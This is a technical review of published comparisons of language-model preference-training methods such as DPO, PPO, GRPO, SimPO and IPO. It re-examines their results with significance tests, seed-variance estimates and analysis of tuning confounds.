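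They then tested whether online training does better only because its data cover more answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new model on them offline. The new model saw the same answers with the same labels, yet on most data sets it did little better than a model trained offline in the ordinary way, with Chatbot Arena a possible exception. Shuffling did harm only when there was a lot of it. So coverage alone isn't enough, and it seems to matter that the model sees answers of the kind it currently writes.

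Better answers didn't close the gap between online and offline training either. When both answers in each pair came from the final online model, offline training barely improved on the starting model. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. Meng and colleagues' Instruct settings sampled both answers from the starting model, so the DPO results in those settings already include some of the benefit of fresh data.

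In models with 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and offline training shrank but persisted on two of the three data sets tested. Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained, are fundamentally important. They did not conclude that offline losses must do worse, because repeatedly updating the data effectively makes the training online.

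*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared these methods on tasks with checkable answers and tasks without. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both did significantly better than offline DPO. Semi-online DPO, in which the copy of the model that writes the answers is updated only occasionally, did nearly as well as fully online training. This suggests that GRPO's advantage over offline DPO comes more from using fresh answers from the model as it trains than from its loss function.

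### Seventeen algorithms and 3,500 runs

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, with more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. The abstract gives the number of algorithms as 17, but the table of win rates lists 18. All the algorithms started from 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma already fine-tuned for the task.

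There were three combinations of task and reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, the reward came from either a learned reward model or a rule that favored word overlap with a human summary and penalized length. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it came only from a learned reward model.

For each algorithm, the researchers tried three values of each of three hyperparameters, or 27 combinations. They picked the best runs by reward and word overlap. For the two tasks with a learned reward, they compared each chosen model with its starting model on 200 prompts. The table gives selected win rates from the larger of two Gemma judges.

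| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

REINFORCE, from 1992, raises the probability of an answer in proportion to its reward. The version with a baseline first subtracts the model's expected reward. In best-of-N training, the model generates several answers and learns to imitate the highest-scoring one.

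Spangher and colleagues report that IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N are consistently among the best performers. They judged this from reward curves and win rates together, without a mean rank or a significance test. They suggest that these algorithms do well because they update the model more directly than PPO, which may restrain it too much, but no experiment isolates that cause.

"Consistently" is too strong for two of the five. On helpfulness and harmlessness, IPO came 13th of 18 and was indistinguishable from the starting model, while best-of-N scored slightly below PPO. GRPO's six-point lead over DPO on summaries is also uncertain, because with 200 prompts and independent results, a gap of that size has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

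Spangher and colleagues also put the judge's accuracy at 70%, which is hard to reconcile with GRPO's 75% win rate. A judge that is right 70% of the time on both wins and losses would give even a model that always wins an average win rate of only 70%. Either GRPO was lucky or the judge was more than 70% accurate on these answers.

The paper never mentions seeds, so its 3,500 runs may not amount to heavy replication. Testing 17 algorithms with 27 hyperparameter combinations each on three tasks would take 1,377 runs, fewer than half the total. The rest could include repeats, but the paper gives no standard deviation across them. The grid must also have differed somewhat from the description, because several of the best learning rates are not among the three values listed.

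The trials compare the algorithms after searches of equal size, but they don't show whether the best of the 27 had a good configuration or a lucky run. The equal grids are still a strength, since no algorithm got extra tries.

The study also can't show whether online training beats offline training, because its DPO collected new preferences during training. It suggests that PPO has no general advantage when DPO gets fresh answers too. DPO led PPO by 11 points on one task and 10 on the other, each a little over two standard errors. But this DPO was unusual, because its best configuration on summaries set a regularization weight called $\beta$ to zero. The standard DPO loss is constant at that value and gives no training signal, so $\beta$ must mean something else here.

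### Other explanations for the gap

| Study | Same labels or reward | Same loss | Fresh answers for both | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Not for safety | No | Only with iterative DPO | More for PPO |
| Ivison and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Pilots for both |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, by design | More for offline |
| Spangher and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, for PPO and DPO | Equal grids |

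Tang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of fresh answers, while Spangher and colleagues tuned the algorithms most fairly and gave each a fixed amount of computing. The other three studies, the only ones that include offline training, did not match the total computing used by the methods. Online training has to generate answers throughout, and PPO also needs a reward model. With the same resources, someone using offline DPO could tune more, train a larger model or label a new round of pairs. Ivison and colleagues acknowledge that PPO takes significantly more computing and that they compared only performance.

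Defenders of DPO can also reply that PPO is only as good as its reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this matters, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. It compares DPO with the two-stage method of training a reward model and then optimizing the language model against it, for example with PPO. If the reward model can represent people's true preferences and the language model can represent the ideal behaviour, both methods reach the same optimum. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method. If only the language model is too limited, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, and training DPO on fresh answers may not close the gap. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

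Experiments on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with three seeds each, tested these predictions. The two-stage method did better than online DPO when half of the language model's layers were frozen, and online DPO did better when the reward model was weakened instead. Because the experiments were designed to match the theory, they show that these effects can occur but not how common the effects are in large models.

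Shi and colleagues favour the reward model when data are limited. It only has to score finished answers, whereas DPO has to learn how each token changes the prospects for the rest of the answer, which is a more complicated target even when the preferences are simple. In their two-token example, where $k$ of $d$ features affect people's preferences, the error from $n$ pairs is proportional to about $k\log d/n$ for the reward model and $d/n$ for DPO. With $k = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the errors are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$. The reward model's smaller error requires a search over small sets of features, which is impractical at scale, and their guarantee for a practical estimator is much weaker.

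Shi and colleagues use the theory to argue that PPO won at programming in Xu and colleagues' study because the reward was nearly perfect, and lost in Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments because the reward model was weak. This explanation is plausible, but it could fit almost any result unless someone measures the reward model's quality beforehand.

Ivison and colleagues measured how the reward model affects PPO, with mixed results. Training the reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but lowered PPO's average from 62.2 to 61.6. A larger reward model raised PPO's average to 62.8. PPO beat DPO's average of 61.0 with all four reward models they tried, so its lead on UltraFeedback did not depend on which of them was used.

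Fresh answers can also make training less reliable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. When a weak reward model chose the preferred answers, some models won more than 90% of comparisons judged by that same reward model, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. For Gemma 2B, with randomly chosen pairs and a reward model specialized in safety, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points. The standard deviation was 15.9 points because some seeds collapsed and others didn't. A single run could therefore make online training look much better or much worse than it usually is.

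## Preference losses compared under common conditions

Researchers who propose a new loss usually also choose and tune the baselines they compare it with. Such claims continue to appear, and *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss that consistently improves on DPO. Comparisons are fairer when researchers train models with several existing losses under the same conditions and have no new loss to promote.

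In an early comparison, *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO from three starting points (raw, fine-tuned and instruction-tuned) and tested the models on 13 benchmarks. They concluded that KTO consistently did best, but their results are less clear. From the instruction-tuned model, IPO scored 7.60 on MT-Bench, while KTO and DPO both scored 7.51. KTO's average over seven reasoning benchmarks was only 0.3 points above DPO's. The study also kept $\beta$ fixed, which favours whichever loss suits the chosen value, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*.

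### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO with four less familiar losses: anchored preference optimization (APO-Zero), noise contrastive alignment (NCA), calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT). They trained every model with supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimization. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss, in most cases with three or four learning rates, and reported the best result.

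Fitting ORPO into this pipeline meant moving its fine-tuning term into a separate stage and adding a $\beta$, which the original loss lacks. In a preliminary experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, separating the stages raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. The ORPO results below are for this revised version, so they can't be used as evidence for the original method.

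The table's summarization column gives the share of 500 Reddit posts for which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference summary. The AlpacaEval 2 columns give length-controlled win rates, and the mathematics columns give average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
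|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (revised) | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
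| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On summarization, seven of the eight losses scored between 90.2% and 92.6%. A score near 91% on 500 posts has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If seven equally good models had independent results, their best and worst scores would typically be 3.4 points apart. With a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible because they all summarized the same posts, the typical gap would be 2.4 points, the same as the observed gap. Chance can therefore explain the differences among the seven. But this is weak evidence that the losses are equally good, because nearly every model beat the reference summaries easily and the judge never compared the models with each other.

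The top four rows are also nearly tied on AlpacaEval 2. With Llama 8B, their scores lie within 1.5 points of each other, and each has a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO leads IPO there by less than 0.1 points. SimPO leads on Arena-Hard, however, and DPO leads on AlpacaEval 2 with the smaller Llama and on mathematics with Qwen 7B. With Mistral 7B, IPO leads on AlpacaEval 2 (24.5% to SimPO's 23.1%), while SimPO leads on Arena-Hard (22.3% to IPO's 15.9%).

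The ranking can even depend on how many of each method's best configurations are included. With Llama 8B, ORPO had the best single run, but its three best configurations averaged 25.7%, the lowest of the four methods. IPO's three best averaged 27.1%.

These results weaken the original case for SimPO. Meng and colleagues trained the same raw Mistral model on the same preference data, and IPO finished almost ten points behind SimPO in their table. Their search for DPO settings may also have been too narrow. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results with a $\beta$ of 0.003 on Llama 8B and 0.005 on Mistral, while Meng and colleagues tried nothing below 0.01. The best $\beta$ also depends on the learning rate, so this doesn't prove that a wider search would have closed the gap. With Llama 8B, DPO had the tuning advantage, with 18 configurations against only seven for SimPO, which were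 all at one learning rate. SimPO still led DPO there by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 on Arena-Hard.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

With the larger models, the top four rows of the table mostly score above the bottom four. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to how a loss uses the scores it gives to the two answers. If $s_w$ is the scaled score of the preferred answer and $s_l$ that of the rejected one, the simplest versions of the two types are

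$$\text{pairwise: } -\log\sigma(s_w - s_l) \qquad\qquad \text{pointwise: } -\log\sigma(s_w) - \log\sigma(-s_l)$$

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. DPO, the revised ORPO, SimPO and IPO are all pairwise. ASFT, APO-Zero and NCA are pointwise, which means they use separate terms to push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down.

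Suppose the preferred and rejected answers to one prompt score 1 and −1, and those to another prompt score 4 and 2. The gap is 2 both times, so the pairwise loss is 0.13 for each. The pointwise loss is 0.63 for the first prompt but 2.15 for the second, because the second prompt's rejected answer has a high score. Training with a pointwise loss will therefore keep pushing that score down hard, even though the pair is already in the right order.

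A permutation test checked whether the advantage of pairwise losses could be luck. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight losses as the first group and leave the other four as the second. For each grouping, the test calculates how far the first group's average lies above the second's. If the type of loss made no difference, the real grouping would be no more likely than any other to give the largest gap. With Llama 8B it did give the largest gap, 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014.

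No result could have produced a lower p-value, however large the gap. The test is also one-sided, and a two-sided version would give 0.029. With Llama 8B the p-value was 0.014 on all four measures they tested, but a Bonferroni correction for four tests would require 0.0125, which this test can never reach. (That correction would be too strict here, since the same eight models produced all four sets of scores.)

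The results for Llama 3B were mixed, with p-values of 0.014 on two measures, 0.057 on a third and 0.44 on MT-Bench. The same test applied to the mathematics averages in the table gives p-values of 0.043 (3/70) for Qwen 7B and 0.014 (1/70) for Qwen 14B.

Cal-DPO, one of the eight losses, doesn't fit the classification well. It counted as pointwise, but it adds separate targets for the two scores to a pairwise term. Without it, the remaining seven losses can form groups of four and three in 35 ways, and the p-value for AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 8B is 0.029.

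The pairwise losses also scored higher on all three instruction-following measures with Mistral 7B, and all four pairwise losses averaged higher on mathematics with Qwen 14B, so the gap is probably not specific to Llama. But testing more models doesn't enlarge the sample of losses. If these particular pointwise losses were poor for some reason other than being pointwise, they would be poor on every model.

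Changing only the type of loss is a better test. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores from two other published losses, AlphaPO and a variant of f-DPO, and put each into both forms. On mathematics with Qwen 14B, the pairwise form was ahead by 2.4 points with AlphaPO's score and 0.9 with f-DPO's. With Qwen 7B, it was ahead by 0.2 and 0.3 points, which is within the noise. ORPO and ASFT are similarly matched, since both score an answer by its odds. ORPO was ahead by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 8B.

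Extra tuning can't explain the pairwise losses' advantage on Llama 8B. Each loss's best configuration was chosen by its AlpacaEval 2 score, which favours losses with more tries, but every pointwise loss had at least 24 configurations on that model and no pairwise loss had more than 24. The choice of judge doesn't explain the advantage either. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the judge on MT-Bench, also rated all four pairwise losses above all four pointwise ones on Llama 8B, though IPO beat APO-Zero by only 0.06 on the ten-point scale.

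The paper does not describe retraining any chosen configuration. Its mathematics scores are averaged over four seeds, but these seem to be seeds for sampling answers. Chance variation between training runs could easily explain a one-point gap between two pairwise losses, but it is unlikely to explain a five-point gap between two groups of four models.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the type of loss matters because pointwise losses use up a model's capacity on the general level of the scores for each prompt, leaving less for ranking the answers correctly. They tested this on tiny networks, averaging results over 1,000 runs. When both answers to some prompts had raised scores, networks with three hidden units ranked pairs less accurately under pointwise losses, but the difference disappeared with more than four units. When no prompt had raised scores, all the losses did equally well.

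Under this explanation, the type of loss matters only for tasks of medium difficulty. Summarization was supposedly too easy for the difference to show, and general instruction-following too hard for a 3B model. This fits the results, but nobody measured the difficulty beforehand, so the explanation could have fit many other patterns too. KTO, which also learns from single answers, was not among the eight losses and would be a good test of the explanation.

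### Twenty losses with five seeds each

Xiaoyi Li's March 2026 study does repeat the training. Li wrote oxRL, a framework with 51 algorithms for post-training language models, and used it for about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The runs cost roughly $700 in computing.

A hundred of these runs compared 20 losses, including DPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Li trained the model five times with each loss, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program checked the answers, so no judge was involved. The table shows eight of the 20 losses, with p-values from t-tests comparing each loss with DPO.

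| Loss | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

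With 19 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/19, or 0.0026. Only SimPO's difference from DPO meets it, and SimPO performed worse. Li concluded that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one percentage point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO. Li compared this result to the GAN losses that failed to beat the original.

The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow, because the losses did differ as configured. Even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the averages of the remaining 18 losses have a variance of 5.8, whereas seed noise alone would give about 1.1. The difference implies that the true averages vary between losses with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. DPO came twelfth of the 20, but Li's tests couldn't show that any particular loss was better than DPO.

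There is also a plausible reason for ORPO to do well on this task. When Li trained the same model by supervised fine-tuning alone, it scored 54.4%, higher than with any of the 20 losses. ORPO includes a fine-tuning term, and DPOP discourages the model from making the preferred answer less likely. But CPO also includes a fine-tuning term, and it led DPO by only 1.7 points.

### What five seeds can detect

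According to Li, five seeds per loss give 80% power to detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, or about one percentage point. A standard t-test calculation gives about 20% power for that effect at the 5% level, and about 2% after the correction for 19 comparisons.

| | Tested at 0.05 | Tested at 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to detect 0.8 standard deviations with five seeds | 20% | 2% |
| Effect that five seeds detect with 80% power, in standard deviations | 2.0 | 3.4 |
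| The same effect in points, if both losses vary as much as DPO | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| Seeds per loss needed to detect 0.8 standard deviations with 80% power | 26 | about 50 |

These ten runs don't show whether ORPO beats DPO. ORPO leads by 4.1 points, or about 2.5 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 6.9 points. Correcting for 19 comparisons widens the interval to about −2 to 10, which includes zero. If Li had compared only ORPO with DPO, the same runs would have shown a significant lead. Even if the true lead were 4.1 points, the corrected test would miss it more than half the time.

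Li also used one configuration per loss, described as its published default, and argued that tuning was unlikely to change the conclusion. But the SimPO configuration was far from any default. Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 and the margin to 0.5, while Meng and colleagues originally used a $\beta$ of 2.0 or 2.5. SimPO reaches its target when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by the margin divided by $\beta$. Meng and colleagues recommend a ratio of about 0.5, which makes the preferred answer's tokens on average about 1.6 times as probable as the rejected answer's. Li's ratio of 5 requires them to be about 150 times as probable.

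Such a target is practically out of reach, so training keeps pushing the model toward it. SimPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma - \beta \times \text{lead})$. With Li's values, the weight is 0.62 when the two answers are level and still 0.60 when the preferred one leads by 1. With a $\beta$ of 2 and a margin of 1, it falls from 0.73 to 0.27 over the same range. In Li's runs, pairs that the model already ranked correctly therefore kept almost their full influence. Gorbatovski and colleagues included 0.1 in every search for SimPO's $\beta$, and the best value was always between 0.5 and 20. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is a valid result for Li's configuration, but it is poor evidence about SimPO in general.

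Some of the other losses may also differ from their original versions. Li classifies ODPO as data augmentation when reporting results, but oxRL's documentation describes it as DPO with a learned offset added to the margin, which changes the loss.

### Seeds that changed nothing

Li discovered during the study that changing the seed often had no effect. The component that shuffles the training data has its own seed, which defaults to zero, and oxRL didn't set it. The models started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order, so supposedly independent runs were identical. DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds.

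This is hard to reconcile with the table of 20 losses, where DPO has a standard deviation of 2.3 points and every loss has a standard deviation of at least 0.6. Li writes that for 12 of the 20 losses, all five seeds ended training with exactly the same loss value. If the five trained models were also identical, they should have scored the same, because Li's evaluation always picked the most probable token.

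Most likely, the 100 runs in the table used working seeds, and the remark about identical values describes an earlier batch. After the repair, Li retrained five methods on the 1.5B model with three seeds each. SimPO averaged 38.7% in these runs, compared with 43.4% before the repair and 38.2% in the table. DPO averaged 49.1%, compared with 51.2% before the repair and 49.8% in the table. Both table entries are closer to the repaired runs. But Li doesn't explain the discrepancy, and if 12 losses really had identical runs, each loss's five results would count as only one and the p-values would be meaningless.

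Li reports repaired runs for only part of the study. The 15 new runs at 1.5B ranked the methods in the same order as before, with supervised fine-tuning first, followed by IPO, KTO, DPO and SimPO. At 3B, DPO had two repaired runs, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%, and the other methods had one each. At 7B, Li had trained every method with two seeds but reports no repaired runs. The fault made the scores identical across seeds at that size too, so each 7B result comes from a single independent run.

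### SimPO from last to first

Li's most striking result, that SimPO was the worst method at 1.5B and the best at 7B, depends on those 7B runs. The rankings use GSM8K's strict scoring rule, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. The flexible rule also accepts an answer found elsewhere in the text.

| Method | 1.5B, strict (three repaired runs) | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
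| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under the flexible rule, SimPO comes fourth of the five methods at 7B, four points behind DPO. It comes first under the strict rule, but its two-point lead over DPO is uncertain. With 1,319 test problems, that lead has a standard error of about 1.4 points, assuming the two results are independent and ignoring variation between training runs.

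Formatting affects scores even more at 3B. The untrained model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. DPO training raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score to 42.9%. Ranking methods by strict score at that size mostly measures how well they teach the format.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested a 7B Qwen 2.5 model on GSM8K, and SimPO came last of their eight losses with 78.9%, against 83.0% for DPO. They had tuned SimPO more extensively than any other loss, searching over 11 values of $\beta$, four learning rates and six margin ratios. They started from the base model and trained on a broader collection of mathematics problems, whereas Li started from the instruction-tuned version and trained on GSM8K itself. Either difference could affect the ranking, but SimPO isn't always the best loss for 7B models.

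A weaker version of the reversal has better support. With the same hyperparameters, SimPO was more than ten points behind DPO at 1.5B and at most about four points behind at 7B under either rule. Model size may not be the cause, because Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7B, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. LoRA limits how far a model can change, which could protect it from a badly configured loss. Li rejected this explanation after also training some 3B models with LoRA, but the list of runs includes no 7B model with all its weights trained, so the effects of model size and LoRA can't be separated at 7B, where SimPO did best.

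### When the gaps disappear

The differences between methods almost vanished when Li tested the 1.5B models on other tasks. On GSM8K, the best method, SGRPO (Li's version of the online method GRPO), scored 58.0%, 19.3 points above the worst. The range was 0.5 points both on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and on the average of three general reasoning benchmarks. Li inferred that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the kind of task used in training.

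All these models were trained only on GSM8K, and the training hardly affected their general reasoning. The untrained model averaged 59.3% on the three benchmarks, and every trained model scored within 0.3 points of that. Because no method changed the average much, the methods could not differ much on it. Li's result therefore concerns how far training on easy mathematics carries over to other tasks. It doesn't show how the losses would compare after training on those tasks.

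In the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, training on varied mathematics problems improved results on harder ones. On MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the fine-tuned Qwen 14B model scored 40.1% before preference optimization. The four pairwise losses raised this to between 54.2% and 55.0%, and the four pointwise losses to between 50.3% and 51.2%. Every pairwise loss gave a score at least three points higher than any pointwise loss, but the scores for the pairwise losses were within one point of each other.

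## The published numbers put through the tests

Papers on preference losses report enough scores for anyone to run the statistical tests they leave out. The calculations below are original unless otherwise attributed. They start with the nine losses that Meng and colleagues compared in four settings.

### Nine losses in four settings

Demšar's procedure treats each setting as one observation and ranks the losses within it. These are the ranks by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

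| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| R-DPO | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 |
| KTO | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.13 |
| IPO | 6 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.75 |
| ORPO | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 8 | 6.13 |
| RRHF | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6.25 |
| SLiC-HF | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| CPO | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.25 |

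If the nine losses were equally good, every mean rank would be close to 5. The squares of the actual mean ranks add up to 273.84, while nine ranks of exactly 5 would give 225. The Friedman statistic is therefore

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12 \times 4}{9 \times 10}\,(273.84 - 225) = 26.05$$

The threshold is 15.5, and the statistic would be 32 if the losses ranked in the same order in every setting. Iman and Davenport's version comes to 13.1, against a threshold of 2.36. Demšar advised using these approximations only with more than ten data sets, but an exact calculation supports the same conclusion. If all nine losses were equally good, the chance that the same one would come first in all four settings is 1 in 729. As tuned, the losses were not equally good on this benchmark.

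The Nemenyi test then looks for the pairs that differ. Its critical difference is

$$CD = 3.102\sqrt{\frac{9 \times 10}{6 \times 4}} = 6.01$$

SimPO's mean rank is 7.25 better than CPO's and 6.50 better than SLiC-HF's, both significant differences. No other pair differs significantly, although R-DPO and CPO are 6.00 apart and miss the threshold by less than 0.01. SimPO and DPO are only 1.75 apart.

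Holm's method, with SimPO as the control, has more power. The standard error of a gap in mean rank is 1.94.

| Compared with SimPO | Gap in mean rank | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 7.25 | 0.0002 | 0.0063 | Yes |
| SLiC-HF | 6.50 | 0.0008 | 0.0071 | Yes |
| RRHF | 5.25 | 0.0067 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| ORPO | 5.13 | 0.0081 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| IPO | 4.75 | 0.014 | 0.0125 | No |
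| KTO | 4.13 | 0.033 | 0.0167 | No |
| DPO | 1.75 | 0.37 | 0.025 | No |
| R-DPO | 1.25 | 0.52 | 0.05 | No |

Holm's method adds RRHF and ORPO to the list. (The more detailed table in the SimPO paper, which assigns some Llama 3 Base scores differently, leads to the same conclusions under both tests.)

SimPO beat all eight rivals in all four settings, so its record against DPO is the same as its record against CPO. The p-values differ only because more methods ranked between SimPO and CPO than between SimPO and DPO. Benavoli and colleagues objected to mean ranks for this reason. The next table applies the Nemenyi test to SimPO and DPO with different sets of competitors, keeping the two methods' scores unchanged.

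| Losses in the comparison | Gap between SimPO and DPO | Critical difference | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1.75 | 6.01 | No |
| SimPO, R-DPO and DPO | 1.75 | 1.66 | Yes |
| SimPO and DPO | 1.00 | 0.98 | Yes |

Dropping six weaker losses from the comparison makes SimPO "significantly better" than DPO, so anyone could produce either verdict by choosing which baselines to print. Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of methods using only that pair's scores. SimPO wins four out of four against each of its eight rivals, which gives an exact p-value of 0.125 for each pair, so none of the differences is significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

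### SimPO and DPO on their own

SimPO led DPO by 6.4, 5.3, 3.8 and 4.4 points. The average lead is 4.98 points and the standard deviation of the four leads is 1.13. Different tests give very different impressions of these four numbers:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact signed-rank test | p = 0.125 |
| Paired t-test | p = 0.003, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 6.8 points |
| Bayesian signed-rank test, region of one point either way | 99.3% probability that SimPO is practically better |
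| Nemenyi formula for two methods | Gap of 1.00 against a critical difference of 0.98 |

With four settings, the signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.125. Leads of 0.1 points or 40 points would give the same answer.

The t-test uses the sizes of the leads. The leads are large compared with how much they vary, so their average is 8.8 standard errors above zero. The test assumes that the leads follow a normal distribution.

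For the Bayesian test, give the invented setting in which the losses tie the weight of one real setting. Each random draw assigns it some share $w$ of the population. Any two real leads average more than one point, and even the smallest lead averages 1.9 points with the tie. Only the tie paired with itself counts as equivalent, and it contributes $w^2$. "SimPO better" is therefore the most common outcome unless $w^2$ exceeds one half, which has probability

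$$\left(1 - \sqrt{0.5}\right)^4 = 0.007$$

The 99.3% depends heavily on choices that can't be settled from the data. If the invented setting is a huge loss for SimPO instead of a tie, the probability drops to 75%. If the region of equivalence is four points either way, it drops to 66%.

The Nemenyi result is wrong because the large-sample approximation gives a p-value of 0.046 here instead of 0.125. Iman and Davenport's correction makes the error worse in this case, because its denominator is zero when one of two methods always wins, so the statistic is infinite.

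Four wins alone are weak evidence, as the signed-rank test shows, but that test does not account for how large and similar the leads are, which is the most informative feature of these data. The t-test does, so it is probably the better guide to whether SimPO would win again in settings like these. It is a poor guide to other settings because these four are not a random sample. Two use Mistral and two use Llama 3, all take their training prompts from UltraFeedback, and one judge compared all the answers on the same 805 test prompts.

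Meng and colleagues later published two more comparisons. SimPO led DPO by 5.5 points when they repeated the Llama 3 Instruct setting with a stronger scoring model, and by 4.6 points with Gemma 2 9B. With these included, SimPO wins six comparisons out of six, which gives an exact p-value of 0.031. But the new Llama 3 comparison reuses a starting model and prompts already in the sample, and without it the p-value is 0.0625. For Gemma, they published one DPO model, which scored 67.8%, and three SimPO models with different learning rates, which scored between 71.0% and 72.4%, so SimPO's lead there doesn't depend on picking its best learning rate.

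### What seed noise could explain

The original result is fairly secure as a comparison of finished models, in which those trained with SimPO scored better on AlpacaEval 2 with that judge. Based on the published standard deviations, the four leads appear to be between 2.2 and 4.1 standard errors from zero even without pairing by prompt, although those standard deviations are for the unadjusted win rates.

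Whether the recipe is better depends on how much the scores would change with new seeds. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between training runs. With one run of each loss in each setting, the average of four leads has a standard error from training of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{4}} = 0.71\sigma$$

The average lead of 4.98 points would be only two standard errors if $\sigma$ were about 3.5 points. Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for win rates on AlpacaEval 2. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found standard deviations of 2.3 points for DPO and 2.1 for SimPO on school mathematics problems. If $\sigma$ were 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, the average lead would be 3.2 standard errors.

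The leads themselves are also evidence against a $\sigma$ as large as 3.5 points. With that much noise, they would typically scatter with a standard deviation of almost 5 points, and four of them would be this close together only about 2% of the time. The t-test can partly allow for seed noise, even though nobody repeated a run, because independent noise in each setting increases the spread of the leads. But four leads give only a rough estimate of that spread, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 4.2 points.

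### What tuning could explain

A test across settings can't detect a tuning advantage that one method has in every setting. If SimPO had 48 tries per setting and DPO had 12, the extra tries alone could give SimPO four wins out of four. They are less likely to explain the size of its leads, because the best of 48 tries is on average only 0.6 standard deviations better than the best of 12.

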